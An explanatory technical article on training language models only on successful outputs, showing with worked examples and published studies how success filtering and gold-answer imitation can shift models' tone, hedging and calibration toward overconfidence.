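# Training a model only on successful outputs: selection bias and its effect on tone and confidence

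## How models are trained on successful outputs, and what confidence means

Training on successful outputs is a common way to improve a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, test each attempt, discard the failures and train a model to imitate the rest. The method especially suits mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results. A model trained this way has imitated thousands of attempts that succeeded and few or none that failed. The worry is that it will then write with more certainty than its accuracy justifies.

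### One problem, from first attempt to training

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of the method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The paper includes some of the resulting training data, so a reader can follow one problem through the process. In this problem, from a collection of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes yesterday, so the correct answer for her earnings is $10.

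GSM8K comes with a worked solution to every question. These solutions are gold examples, meaning outputs that someone wrote or approved as the reference answer to a prompt. The researchers first trained LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, on these examples by supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in an example, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

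The fine-tuned model then served as the teacher, the model whose outputs another model will imitate. It attempted every training question 100 times, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts varied. A trajectory is everything a model writes and does in one attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, and the reasoning trace is the part in which it works towards the answer in words. A trajectory for the babysitting problem is a few lines long, while one for a programming agent includes every file the agent opens and every command it runs.

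The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. Here it was an answer key plus an automatic check of each calculation. The paper prints no failed attempts at the babysitting problem, but suppose one multiplied 12 by 50 and got 600 dollars. That answer doesn't match the key, so the attempt is discarded. The rule that keeps the passing trajectories and discards the rest is the success filter. Yuan and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, keeping one solution for each distinct list of equations. They show five remaining solutions to the babysitting problem. One works out a rate of 20 cents a minute and multiplies by 50, another converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour, and another does the whole calculation in a single line.

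Finally the researchers took a fresh copy of LLaMA, the student, and fine-tuned it on the gold examples and the surviving solutions together. Written out, supervised fine-tuning makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(τ | x)

Here x is a task, τ is a trajectory, p(τ | x) is the probability the student assigns to that trajectory given the task, and the sum runs over the pairs in the training set. The 600-dollar attempt is not in the sum, so training does not mark it as an error.

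When the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was the teacher, about 53% of its attempts passed, and the researchers discarded the rest. The student's accuracy on new questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when the researchers pooled solutions from several models. A 33-billion-parameter teacher passed about 89% of the time, but its solutions mostly repeated one another and its student did not improve.

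This verifier checks the result and the arithmetic, but not whether the reasoning makes sense. One of the five babysitting solutions that passed wrongly describes the 20 cents as pay for an hour. Another solution that passed, for a longer problem about enrolment in a German class, makes an early mistake and reaches 66 students where the correct running total is 76. It then adds ten students without explanation and so gets the right final answer. Both solutions went into the training data as successes.

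### From STaR to the model reports of 2026

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it write a reasoning trace and an answer for each training question. They kept the traces that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to generate the next set of traces. The researchers stated their assumption that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one.

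The researchers also noticed that a question the model always gets wrong supplies no training signal, so the loop stalls once the model has solved every question it can. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the hint before training. With this addition, the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

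Zelikman and colleagues described their filter as approximating reinforcement learning in which a reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the training signal from each attempt, so failed attempts drop out. Many current forms of reinforcement learning treat failures differently. In the training of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the weight of an attempt is the difference between its score and the average score of all attempts at the same task, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If three attempts out of four succeed, each success gets a weight of about +0.6 and the failure gets about −1.7, so training lowers the probability of the failed attempt. Fine-tuning on filtered successes has no negative weights.

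In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the success filter on a much larger scale. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sampled several responses to each prompt from a partly trained version of the model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where no fixed rule could check an answer, another model compared it with a reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because these were hard to read, so the filter selected partly for style. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then trained smaller student models on the same 800,000 examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) identifies these students as Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation.

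The practice is still in use. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes it as a separate stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled four attempts per query and kept about a million examples. They also favoured queries on which the attempts agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. This probably made queries on which the model gave inconsistent answers rarer in the data.

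*Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3 as the teacher and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B as the student. The teacher attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, and *Marathoner* kept the 40,820 trajectories that passed every test. No program yielded more than 14,159 of these, so in each program at least 73% of the tasks produced no trajectory that was kept. A success filter can also work without tests or an answer key. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept only samples with the top score on all five dimensions of a quality rating.

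Developers have a good reason to discard failed outputs before training. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of the model GLM-4.6, one trained on filtered trajectories and one on unfiltered ones. The base model averaged 0.405 across a set of benchmarks. Unfiltered training lowered the average to 0.205, while filtered training raised it to 0.421. In this case the filter mainly prevented damage, since the gain over the base model was small.

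### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection while overlooking those that did not, and it often makes the odds look better than they are. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, studied how to reduce the loss of bombers to enemy fire, using the damage on aircraft that had returned. He proposed adding armour where those aircraft had no holes, because bombers could be hit where the holes were and still get home, while bombers hit in other places had not come back. Success-filtered training data likewise include only the trajectories that succeeded. Wald could reason about the missing aircraft because he knew they existed, but the student's training data contain no record that other trajectories failed.

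Training only on successful outputs also skews the data toward tasks the model can already solve. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi-K2.6 attempt 2,401 programming tasks five times each. It solved 1,569 of them at least once and 832 never. Five more attempts at each unsolved task solved only a small portion of them, which suggests that the model lacked some ability and was not merely unlucky. Standard rejection-sampling fine-tuning drops all 832 tasks and keeps only trajectories that go from a bug report to a working fix.

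### Three things called confidence

Whether a student model trained on such data becomes overconfident depends on how we measure confidence, because "confidence" can mean at least three things.

One is the probability that the model gives to its tokens. This is a number inside the model, which a researcher with access can read off directly. It needs care when the model reasons before it answers. Zelikman and colleagues write the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over all the reasoning traces r that the model might produce:

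p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Once a model has written "50 times 0.2 equals", it gives the token "10" a probability close to 1. After "12 times 50 equals", it is just as certain of "600", even if the reasoning that led there was wrong. Much of the real uncertainty is about which trace the model will write, and this becomes visible only when repeated attempts come out differently.

Confidence can also mean stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model gives in its output, as in "I am 90% sure". The model generates this number token by token like any other text, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities. Confidence can also refer to tone, which depends largely on whether the model uses words such as "maybe" or "wait" that signal uncertainty.

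A model's probability for an answer, its stated confidence and the confidence of its tone can differ within one response. Suppose a student model answers 600 dollars to the babysitting problem in 20 of 100 attempts, so its probability for that answer is roughly 20%. In one of those attempts, it explains as confidently as a textbook that Weng earned 600 dollars, then adds that it is 70% sure.

Real trajectories give some reason for caution about attributing a model's tone to the success filter. Yuan and colleagues show a wrong solution to a problem about a man who buys a house for 80,000 dollars, spends 50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model treats 150% as 15% and reports a profit of 42,000 dollars instead of 70,000. Even its last subtraction does not yield 42,000. The wording shows no sign of these errors, but the model had been fine-tuned on GSM8K's gold examples without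 a success filter, so the filter cannot explain its confident tone. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a training example of the opposite case. Its reasoning trace is full of "Hmm" and "Wait", and at one point the model writes "that seems too simplified" and goes back over its steps. The trajectory passed the filter with these doubts included because the answer was correct, though the tidy solution after the trace has none of them.

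A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every level c. If only 50 out of 100 answers given at 70% confidence are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level. Measuring this takes many answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. The definition applies readily to token probabilities and stated confidence, and researchers have several ways to summarize the gap between these and accuracy. Tone has no numerical scale, so applying the definition to it requires first assigning probabilities to words like "probably".

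A model can be well calibrated even if many of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, although its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A rise in confidence after training is also not a fault in itself. The student's accuracy went from 35.9% to 41.7%, so only a rise in confidence of more than about six points on questions of that kind would be unwarranted.

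Training a model only on successful outputs may make it overconfident for three reasons, which can all occur in a single training run. First, removing failures may leave the model with too few examples of wrong attempts. Second, if the outputs come from a teacher that knows more than the model, because it is stronger or was shown the solution, the model may learn the teacher's confident tone without the knowledge that justified it. Third, the person or model judging the outputs may favour those that sound sure over equally accurate ones that admit doubt.

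## What discarding failures does to the training data

A success filter does not rewrite the trajectories that pass. It changes how common each kind of wording is among the training examples, and Bayes' rule gives the exact size of that change. Let h be a partial output, meaning the task plus everything the teacher has written so far, and let a be a possible next token. Among the trajectories that survive the filter, a follows h with probability

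q(a | h) = p(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / P(success | h)

Here p(a | h) is the probability that the teacher writes a after h, before any filtering. P(success | h, a) is the chance that an attempt passes the test if it reaches h and continues with a. P(success | h) is that chance averaged over everything the teacher might write next. Filtering makes a token more common if its chance of success is above this average and less common if it is below.

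By definition, q(a | h) is the share of passing attempts through h that continue with a. That share equals the probability of writing a after h and passing, which is p(a | h) × P(success | h, a), divided by the overall probability of passing after h. Russo (2026) gives this derivation in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* and points out that the loss in supervised fine-tuning on the surviving trajectories is smallest when the student's probabilities equal q.

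### From single tokens to whole answers

The babysitting problem, with invented numbers, illustrates the formula for one token. Suppose the teacher has written that Weng earned "12 ×" and continues with "50" in 40% of attempts and with "0.8333", the 50 minutes as a fraction of an hour, in the other 60%. Of the attempts with "50", 10% later divide by 60 and pass. Of the attempts with "0.8333", 90% pass. The average chance of passing is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so the filter lowers the probability of "50" from 40% to 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.58, or about 7%.

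Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a trajectory cancels the success terms except at the two ends. The probability of a complete trajectory is divided by the overall pass rate if it passes and becomes zero if it fails. If 60% of attempts at a question pass, each passing trajectory becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as common. The filter therefore doesn't change how common passing answers are relative to each other. If a teacher writes a careful correct solution three times as often as a sloppy correct one, the filtered data will have the same ratio.

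A student that reproduced q perfectly would therefore get that question right every time, so complete certainty would be justified. Real students are much less accurate. The one that Yuan and colleagues trained on the smallest teacher's solutions got 41.7% of new questions right. Such a student may learn the style of answers that are always correct without becoming nearly as accurate.

Russo also shows that, for a single question, the student's success rate differs from that of a perfect copy by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which the student's average loss per trajectory exceeds the minimum. An excess of 0.02 allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points. But loss adds up over tokens, so in a trace of 5,000 tokens, an excess of 0.0001 per token comes to 0.5, which allows a drop of up to 50 percentage points.

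### What happens to hedging

Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It hedges, meaning it expresses uncertainty, in 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Not hedged | 540 | 200 | 740 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The teacher hedges in 26% of its answers. The filter keeps only the 600 right answers, and 60 of those contain a hedge, so the rate falls to 10%. The formula gives the same result if we treat hedging as a single action and pool the questions. The probability of a hedge is 0.26, the chance of success given a hedge is 60/260, and the overall chance of success is 0.6, so q = 0.26 × (60/260) / 0.6 = 0.10.

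Now suppose the student is weaker than the teacher and gets only 40% of the questions right. If it hedged on right and wrong answers at the same rates as the teacher, it would hedge in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% of its answers. The student should hedge more often than the teacher, but only 10% of the answers in its training data contain hedging, less than a third of the rate it needs.

Measurements on real models show the same pattern in a weaker form. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. These figures imply that the models hedged in about 17% of all answers, so keeping only the successes would have lowered the share to 11%. A student with 40% accuracy that hedged its right and wrong answers at the same rates as these models would hedge about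 19% of the time. The filtered data would fall 8 percentage points short of that rate, compared with 24 in the invented example. The gap is smaller because these models' hedges were a poor guide to error. The tone of an answer separated right from wrong with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 8,282 reasoning traces from language models. It found that acknowledgements of uncertainty were more common in incorrect traces, while a behaviour it labels confidence calibration was far more common in correct ones. Keeping only the correct traces would therefore make acknowledgements of uncertainty rarer and confidence calibration more common, so filtering does not necessarily shift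 tone in one direction.

Discarding failures may remove some features from the data altogether. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to judge other models' outputs, considers cases in which a trivial rule and a robust one disagree. If such cases are more common among failures than among successes, filtering makes them rarer. If they make up a share ε of the successes, a training set of N successes contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^N. By the same calculation, a type of warning that appears in one in 1,000 successful answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 such answers.

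### Why successes cannot teach what precedes an error

Before filtering, 77% of the hedged answers in the example are wrong (200 out of 260), compared with 27% of the unhedged ones (200 out of 740), so a hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong. The filter leaves 60 hedged and 540 unhedged answers, all correct, so nothing in the remaining data links a hedge, or any other signal, to being wrong. The student can still learn which kinds of correct answers the teacher hedged, but it can't learn from these examples how often hedged answers are wrong.

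The position of the hedge also matters. Suppose the teacher answers first and then adds a remark such as "but I am not certain". By then the answer is already right or wrong. If it is right, the formula leaves the probability of the remark unchanged. If it is wrong, P(success | h) is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because no surviving trajectory contains that partial output. When the student later writes that Weng earned 600 dollars, no filtered example shows how to continue, so what it writes next depends on its earlier training and on how it generalizes from correct answers.

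Failed traces contain usable warning signs. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes two patterns in the uncertainty of a model's tokens. In one, the model commits to a wrong path early, and the signs of failure are clearest in the first part of the trace. In the other, it never settles on a path, and its uncertainty builds until the end. The paper defines a failure as a trace with an incorrect final answer, so filtering with a perfect answer key would remove every example of both patterns.

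The problem is easiest to see for stated confidence. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a number c between 0 and 1 and penalizes it by the squared error, which is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. For a question the model gets right with probability s, the average penalty over all attempts is

s(1 − c)² + (1 − s)c²

Suppose a model states a confidence c in each answer, is right a fraction s of the time, and is trained to minimize the squared error of c. Over all attempts, the expected error is s(1 − c)² + (1 − s)c², which is smallest at c = s. If failures are discarded, only (1 − c)² remains, which is smallest at c = 1 whatever s is. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore be trained to state 100% confidence. A developer who wants calibrated confidence has to compute the target from all attempts, including failures.

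Ordinary fine-tuning on successes has a milder effect, because the student copies the confidence levels the teacher stated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated teacher states 90% confidence on 500 questions and 30% on another 500. It gets 450 of the first group and 150 of the second right. Its average stated confidence is 60% before the filter and 75% after it, since three quarters of the remaining answers come from the 90% group. The teacher appears underconfident in the filtered data, because all the remaining answers are correct, including those it gave at 30%.

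### Hard questions become rare

The filter also changes the mix of questions, because questions that the teacher often fails leave fewer trajectories. In Russo's version of this result, a question's share of the surviving data equals its original share times its success rate, divided by the average success rate.

Suppose half the questions are easy ones, which the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time, and half are hard ones, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. With four attempts at each, an easy question yields 3.6 passing trajectories on average and a hard one 0.4. If the developer keeps every passing trajectory, hard questions fall from 50% of the data to 10%. More attempts do not change this share, because both counts grow in proportion.

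Keeping at most one passing trajectory per question reduces the effect. An easy question then almost always stays in the data, and a hard one stays if at least one of four attempts passes, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Hard questions therefore make up 0.34/1.34 of the data, or about 26%. With this rule, more attempts do help, and at 100 attempts per question, the number Yuan and colleagues used, the hard questions return to almost half. But the rule also removes information about difficulty, because a question the teacher solved once in four attempts and one it solved all four times each contribute one correct answer.

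Questions with a success rate near zero stay missing under either rule, as the 832 unsolved tasks in *FailForge* would. If the teacher solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a pass. The student may still be able to learn to solve such questions. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B failed 23 questions from a mathematics benchmark in all 16 of its attempts at each. After training on corrected versions of its own attempts, it solved 9 of the 23.

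In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a different form of distillation, in which a teacher scores each token of the student's own attempts. They argue that a teacher that fails a question can still give useful guidance on parts of the student's attempt, so dropping the question may waste that guidance. They kept these questions, with weights that varied by trajectory, and a student with 4 billion parameters scored 69.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 66.4% for a baseline without the weights.

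### When hedging survives the filter

A serious objection to the hedging example is that it pools 1,000 questions, whereas the formula applies to one partial output at a time. From a given partial output, the teacher's next token depends only on that text and a random draw, so P(success | h, a) measures how writing a changes the chance of success from that point on. If writing "perhaps" makes no difference to the rest of the attempt, the filter leaves its probability unchanged. If writing "wait" leads the teacher to recheck a step and catch a mistake, the filter makes "wait" more common. This is one way traces full of doubt, like the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, can remain common after filtering.

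The totals in the example are also consistent with this more favourable account. Suppose that 625 of the 1,000 questions are easy for the teacher, which gets 90% of them right, and 375 are hard, with 10% right. Suppose also that the teacher hedges on 6.8% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, and that on any given question it is equally likely to hedge whether its answer is right or wrong. These rates reproduce every number in the table. Hedging still falls from 26% to 10% after the filter, but only because hard questions shrink from 37.5% of the data to about 6%. The teacher still hedges on 58% of the hard questions that remain.

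A student that can tell hard questions from easy ones could learn both rates and hedge on 26% of the original questions, as the teacher does. That is still 8 points below the 34% that suits a student with 40% accuracy, because the student is imitating a teacher that makes fewer mistakes. Training on all 1,000 answers would produce the same shortfall, so the filter is not responsible for it. If the student cannot tell the questions apart, it hedges 10% of the time on both kinds, and the filter accounts for the further 16 points. In practice the student may fall between the two, because it has only about 38 surviving answers to hard questions from which to learn the higher rate.

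The evidence does not settle which account fits real models better. *Wrong with Confidence* compared fully specified questions with underspecified ones, which leave out what the question refers to. On both types, the models hedged more often in wrong answers than in right ones (22.3% versus 8.2% on fully specified questions, and 27.3% versus 16.4% on underspecified ones). But questions within each type still differ in difficulty, which could explain some or all of the gap. A cleaner test would compare right and wrong attempts at the same question.

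The student also starts with what it learned in earlier training. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) measured how DeepSeek-V3.2 spread its probability over possible answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The average entropy, a measure of this spread, was 1.567 nats when the model was wrong and 0.844 when it was right. The probability of its chosen answer averaged about 25% when wrong and 55% when right. A model's token probabilities can therefore carry a signal of its errors even if its wording does not. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a reason to expect some of this signal to survive fine-tuning on successes, at least when the teacher is a copy of the student. Training without negative examples encourages a model to stay close to the source of its data, which in that case is its own earlier behaviour. Neither finding shows how much of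 the signal remains after heavy fine-tuning.

### Why the filter improves the student

The same formula that can make hedges rarer also explains why the method works. In the babysitting example, the filter lowers the probability of "50" from 40% to 7%. If the student copies that one change and otherwise continues as before, its success rate rises from 58% to about 84%. Russo proves a general result for policies, the reinforcement learning term for rules that assign probabilities to the possible next actions. An exact copy of the filtered behaviour never has a lower success rate than the original, provided that passing the test is really the goal. The relative gain at each point is at least the variance of the success rates across the possible actions divided by the square of their average. In the example this ratio is 0.46, and increasing 58% by 46% gives the same result of about 84%.

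The filter has almost no effect when the choice of action makes little difference to success. In Russo's example, a player chooses between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks each half the time wins 50% of the time. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the winning plays, and a player who copies that share wins 50.005% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better machine. Rare actions can also stay rare after filtering, because the filter multiplies a token's probability by at most 1/P(success | h). If half the attempts pass, a useful check that the teacher writes 1% of the time can reach at most 2% in one round.

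Repeating the process produces larger changes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, repeated exact filtering leads to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy already took. With the two slot machines, the player needs about 110 rounds to reach the point of choosing the better one 90% of the time. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so in this idealized setting repeated filtering can't introduce a check that the first teacher never made.

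*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) reaches the more guarded conclusion that fine-tuning on the filtered successes maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. That objective is the student's expected reward, which here is its success rate. We can estimate it from the teacher's attempts by weighting each success by r, the student's probability for that trajectory divided by the teacher's. Since r is always at least 1 + log r, replacing r with 1 + log r gives a quantity that can never exceed the true success rate. The only part of this bound that training can change is the student's log-probability of the successes, which is what fine-tuning on them maximizes.

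The two sides are equal when r = 1, meaning the student and teacher give the trajectory the same probability. If the student makes a successful trajectory three times as likely, r is 3 but 1 + log r is only about 2.1. The bound therefore becomes looser as the student moves away from the teacher, and a better fit to the filtered data becomes a less reliable guide to the actual success rate. Qin and Springenberg propose reweighting the examples during training to keep the bound tighter. Neither argument covers calibration, because both use success rate as the only measure of a policy.

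### Luck

The results so far assume that the model's text alone determines success. An agent's success also depends on its surroundings, which may respond differently to the same action. Suppose an agent takes a gamble that wins 30% of the time. In 1,000 tries it wins about 300, the filter discards the other 700, and in the remaining data the gamble always wins. Russo notes that a student trained on such data can copy the actions but cannot recreate the luck that made them succeed.

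Discarding failures damages the student's expectations more than its choices. If the teacher splits its attempts equally between a gamble that succeeds 30% of the time and a safe action that always succeeds, it succeeds 65% of the time overall. After the failures are discarded, the gamble makes up 23% of the remaining trajectories, and a student that copies this mix succeeds about 84% of the time. But the gamble succeeds in every example the student sees, so a student that learned to predict results from these examples would expect it to succeed every time.

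The choices can also be bad if some failures are worse than others. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions that the teacher picks equally often. One always earns 1 point. Another is a gamble that sometimes earns 1 point but loses 2.5 on average. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1 point, a third used the gamble and two thirds used the safe action. A student that imitates these attempts averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17 points per game, although the safe action alone would earn 1. More data would not help, because the losing gambles never enter the data. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, which covers the chance of passing the test but not the size of the losses.

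Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate successes can reliably reproduce them only if its environment responds the same way in the selected data as in the full data. A model that solves a mathematics problem in text alone meets this condition, since nothing outside the model responds to it. A programming agent may not meet it if, for example, a test sometimes passes by chance or a download works only on some days.

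A model can also succeed by luck on text-only tasks. If it guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question, it is right a quarter of the time, and the filter keeps those correct guesses along with whatever reasoning came before them. A student model trained on them may memorize the answer to that question, but on a new question the same kind of reasoning is still right only a quarter of the time, even though every training example of it ended in a correct answer.

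A stricter filter can select more for luck. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1. If we keep only plays that paid more than 0.9, the good machine passes 58% of the time and a typical erratic one about 20%. If we raise the threshold to 0.99, the good machine passes only 1.5% of the time and the erratic one about 6%, so the filter favours the worse machines. If quality scores vary a good deal by chance, the same could happen when developers keep only outputs with the highest possible score, as with *LLM-jp-4*.

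## Writing the examples: gold answers and teachers who can see the solution

A correct example can teach overconfidence even before any filtering, because its writer may have known something the student doesn't, and the finished text contains only the conclusion. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) makes this argument about behaviour cloning, which trains a model to make an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on gold examples is behaviour cloning applied to text.

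### When the writer knows more than the student

In Gao's example, an expert with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask questions about everyday matters. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but if it imitates the expert, it will ask only as often as the expert did. When it needs to ask and doesn't, it has to guess the missing information, and it then acts on the guess as confidently as the expert acted on knowledge.

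Suppose a support worker tells customers where their parcels are. The worker looks up each parcel on a tracking screen, but the saved transcripts contain only the customer's question and the reply. In 60% of the transcripts the parcel has left the warehouse, in the other 40% it is delayed, and every reply is true. A student trained on the transcripts has no tracking screen. It can best imitate the worker by writing "It has left the warehouse" 60% of the time and "It is delayed" 40% of the time, whatever has happened to the parcel. It will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of cases. It will never write that it doesn't know, because the worker could always look up the answer and so never wrote that.

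The student's token probabilities are well calibrated here. It gives "left" a probability of 60%, and 60% of parcels have left. The fault is in the tone, because each reply reads as if someone had looked the parcel up. Gao explains this with a standard identity. If h is the information that only the expert had, the probability of a text x is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

where the sum runs over everything h might have been. Drawing a text from P(x) therefore gives the same result as making up a value of h and then writing what an expert who had seen that value would write.

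Filtering for success can't remove this fault, since all the transcripts are correct, and adding more transcripts can't either. If developers forget to give the model some piece of information, they can't tell from its output. The expert and the student can also differ in skill. If the expert is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a student that is bad at it will use the calculator too seldom. When the student knows more than the expert, it gathers information it doesn't need, which Gao considers less dangerous.

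Gao expected reinforcement learning to favour calibration because a consistently overconfident agent would earn less reward. Whether it does depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a confident guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

The student can make matters worse by treating its guess as correct. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always holds the prize, which is true when the expert chooses. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box half the time, then predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although the real chance is one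 half.

The model has treated its own choice as evidence. When the expert opens box 1, that is good evidence that the prize is there, because the expert knew. When the model opens box 1 at random, it is no evidence at all. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action that the model chose itself, a notation from the study of causation:

P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

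Imitation leads the model to assign a probability of 1 where it should assign one half. If it then finds the frog, it has no training examples of what to do next, because the expert never opened the wrong box. Success-filtered data also lack examples of what to do after a wrong answer.

Each word that a language model writes is a choice of this kind. Once the support model has written that a parcel left the warehouse, it may treat that statement as something it read on a screen and go on to promise a delivery date. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when what the model can observe reveals what the expert knew. In the parcel example, that means putting the tracking record into the transcript. Gao considered the same remedy but thought it impractical in general, because people leave so much unsaid.

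### Facts the student has never met

Gao's argument implies that a correct gold answer can do harm if the student model hasn't already learned the fact behind it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as who founded an organization or where a town is.

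The researchers first tested which facts the model could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, and for each set they recorded its most probable answer and 16 random ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions. For example, when they asked where Benedict is, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas but never the correct one, Hubbard County. The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each fine-tuned model on questions outside its training set.

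The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had picked up few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and the unknown facts did clear damage. Across the runs, accuracy on new questions roughly followed a straight line:

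accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model had learned. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set was therefore associated with a loss of about 0.8 points.

In the most extreme run, the student trained only on facts the original model didn't know. On questions the original model could answer reliably, the student scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Every answer in its training data was true, and no filter had removed failures, yet training made it give wrong answers about facts it had known. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

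In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a student struggles to learn the individual answers in such examples, but can reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. It then falls back on that pattern whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the letters A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the student's guesses came to that half-and-half split. When the training answers covered all four letters evenly, the student's guesses moved toward an even split across all four instead.

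In ordinary gold data, the answers to unfamiliar questions are specific names, dates and places, so the student gives the same kind of answer when it meets an unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues trained a model on true answers to trivia questions, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model defaulted to "I don't know" instead.

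Both experiments used models that are now old and questions with very short answers, and neither measured how confident the wrong answers sounded. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) studies the same problem but separates types of knowledge that earlier studies mixed in training. It also describes a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A student might therefore state a falsehood because it has learned always to supply an answer, or because a newly learned answer appears in an unrelated context.

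A student can also pick up a stronger teacher's manner without its ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate commercial systems such as ChatGPT. The models improved in style, persona and instruction-following but fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who judged the outputs had trouble telling the imitations from the originals, despite clear differences in ability.

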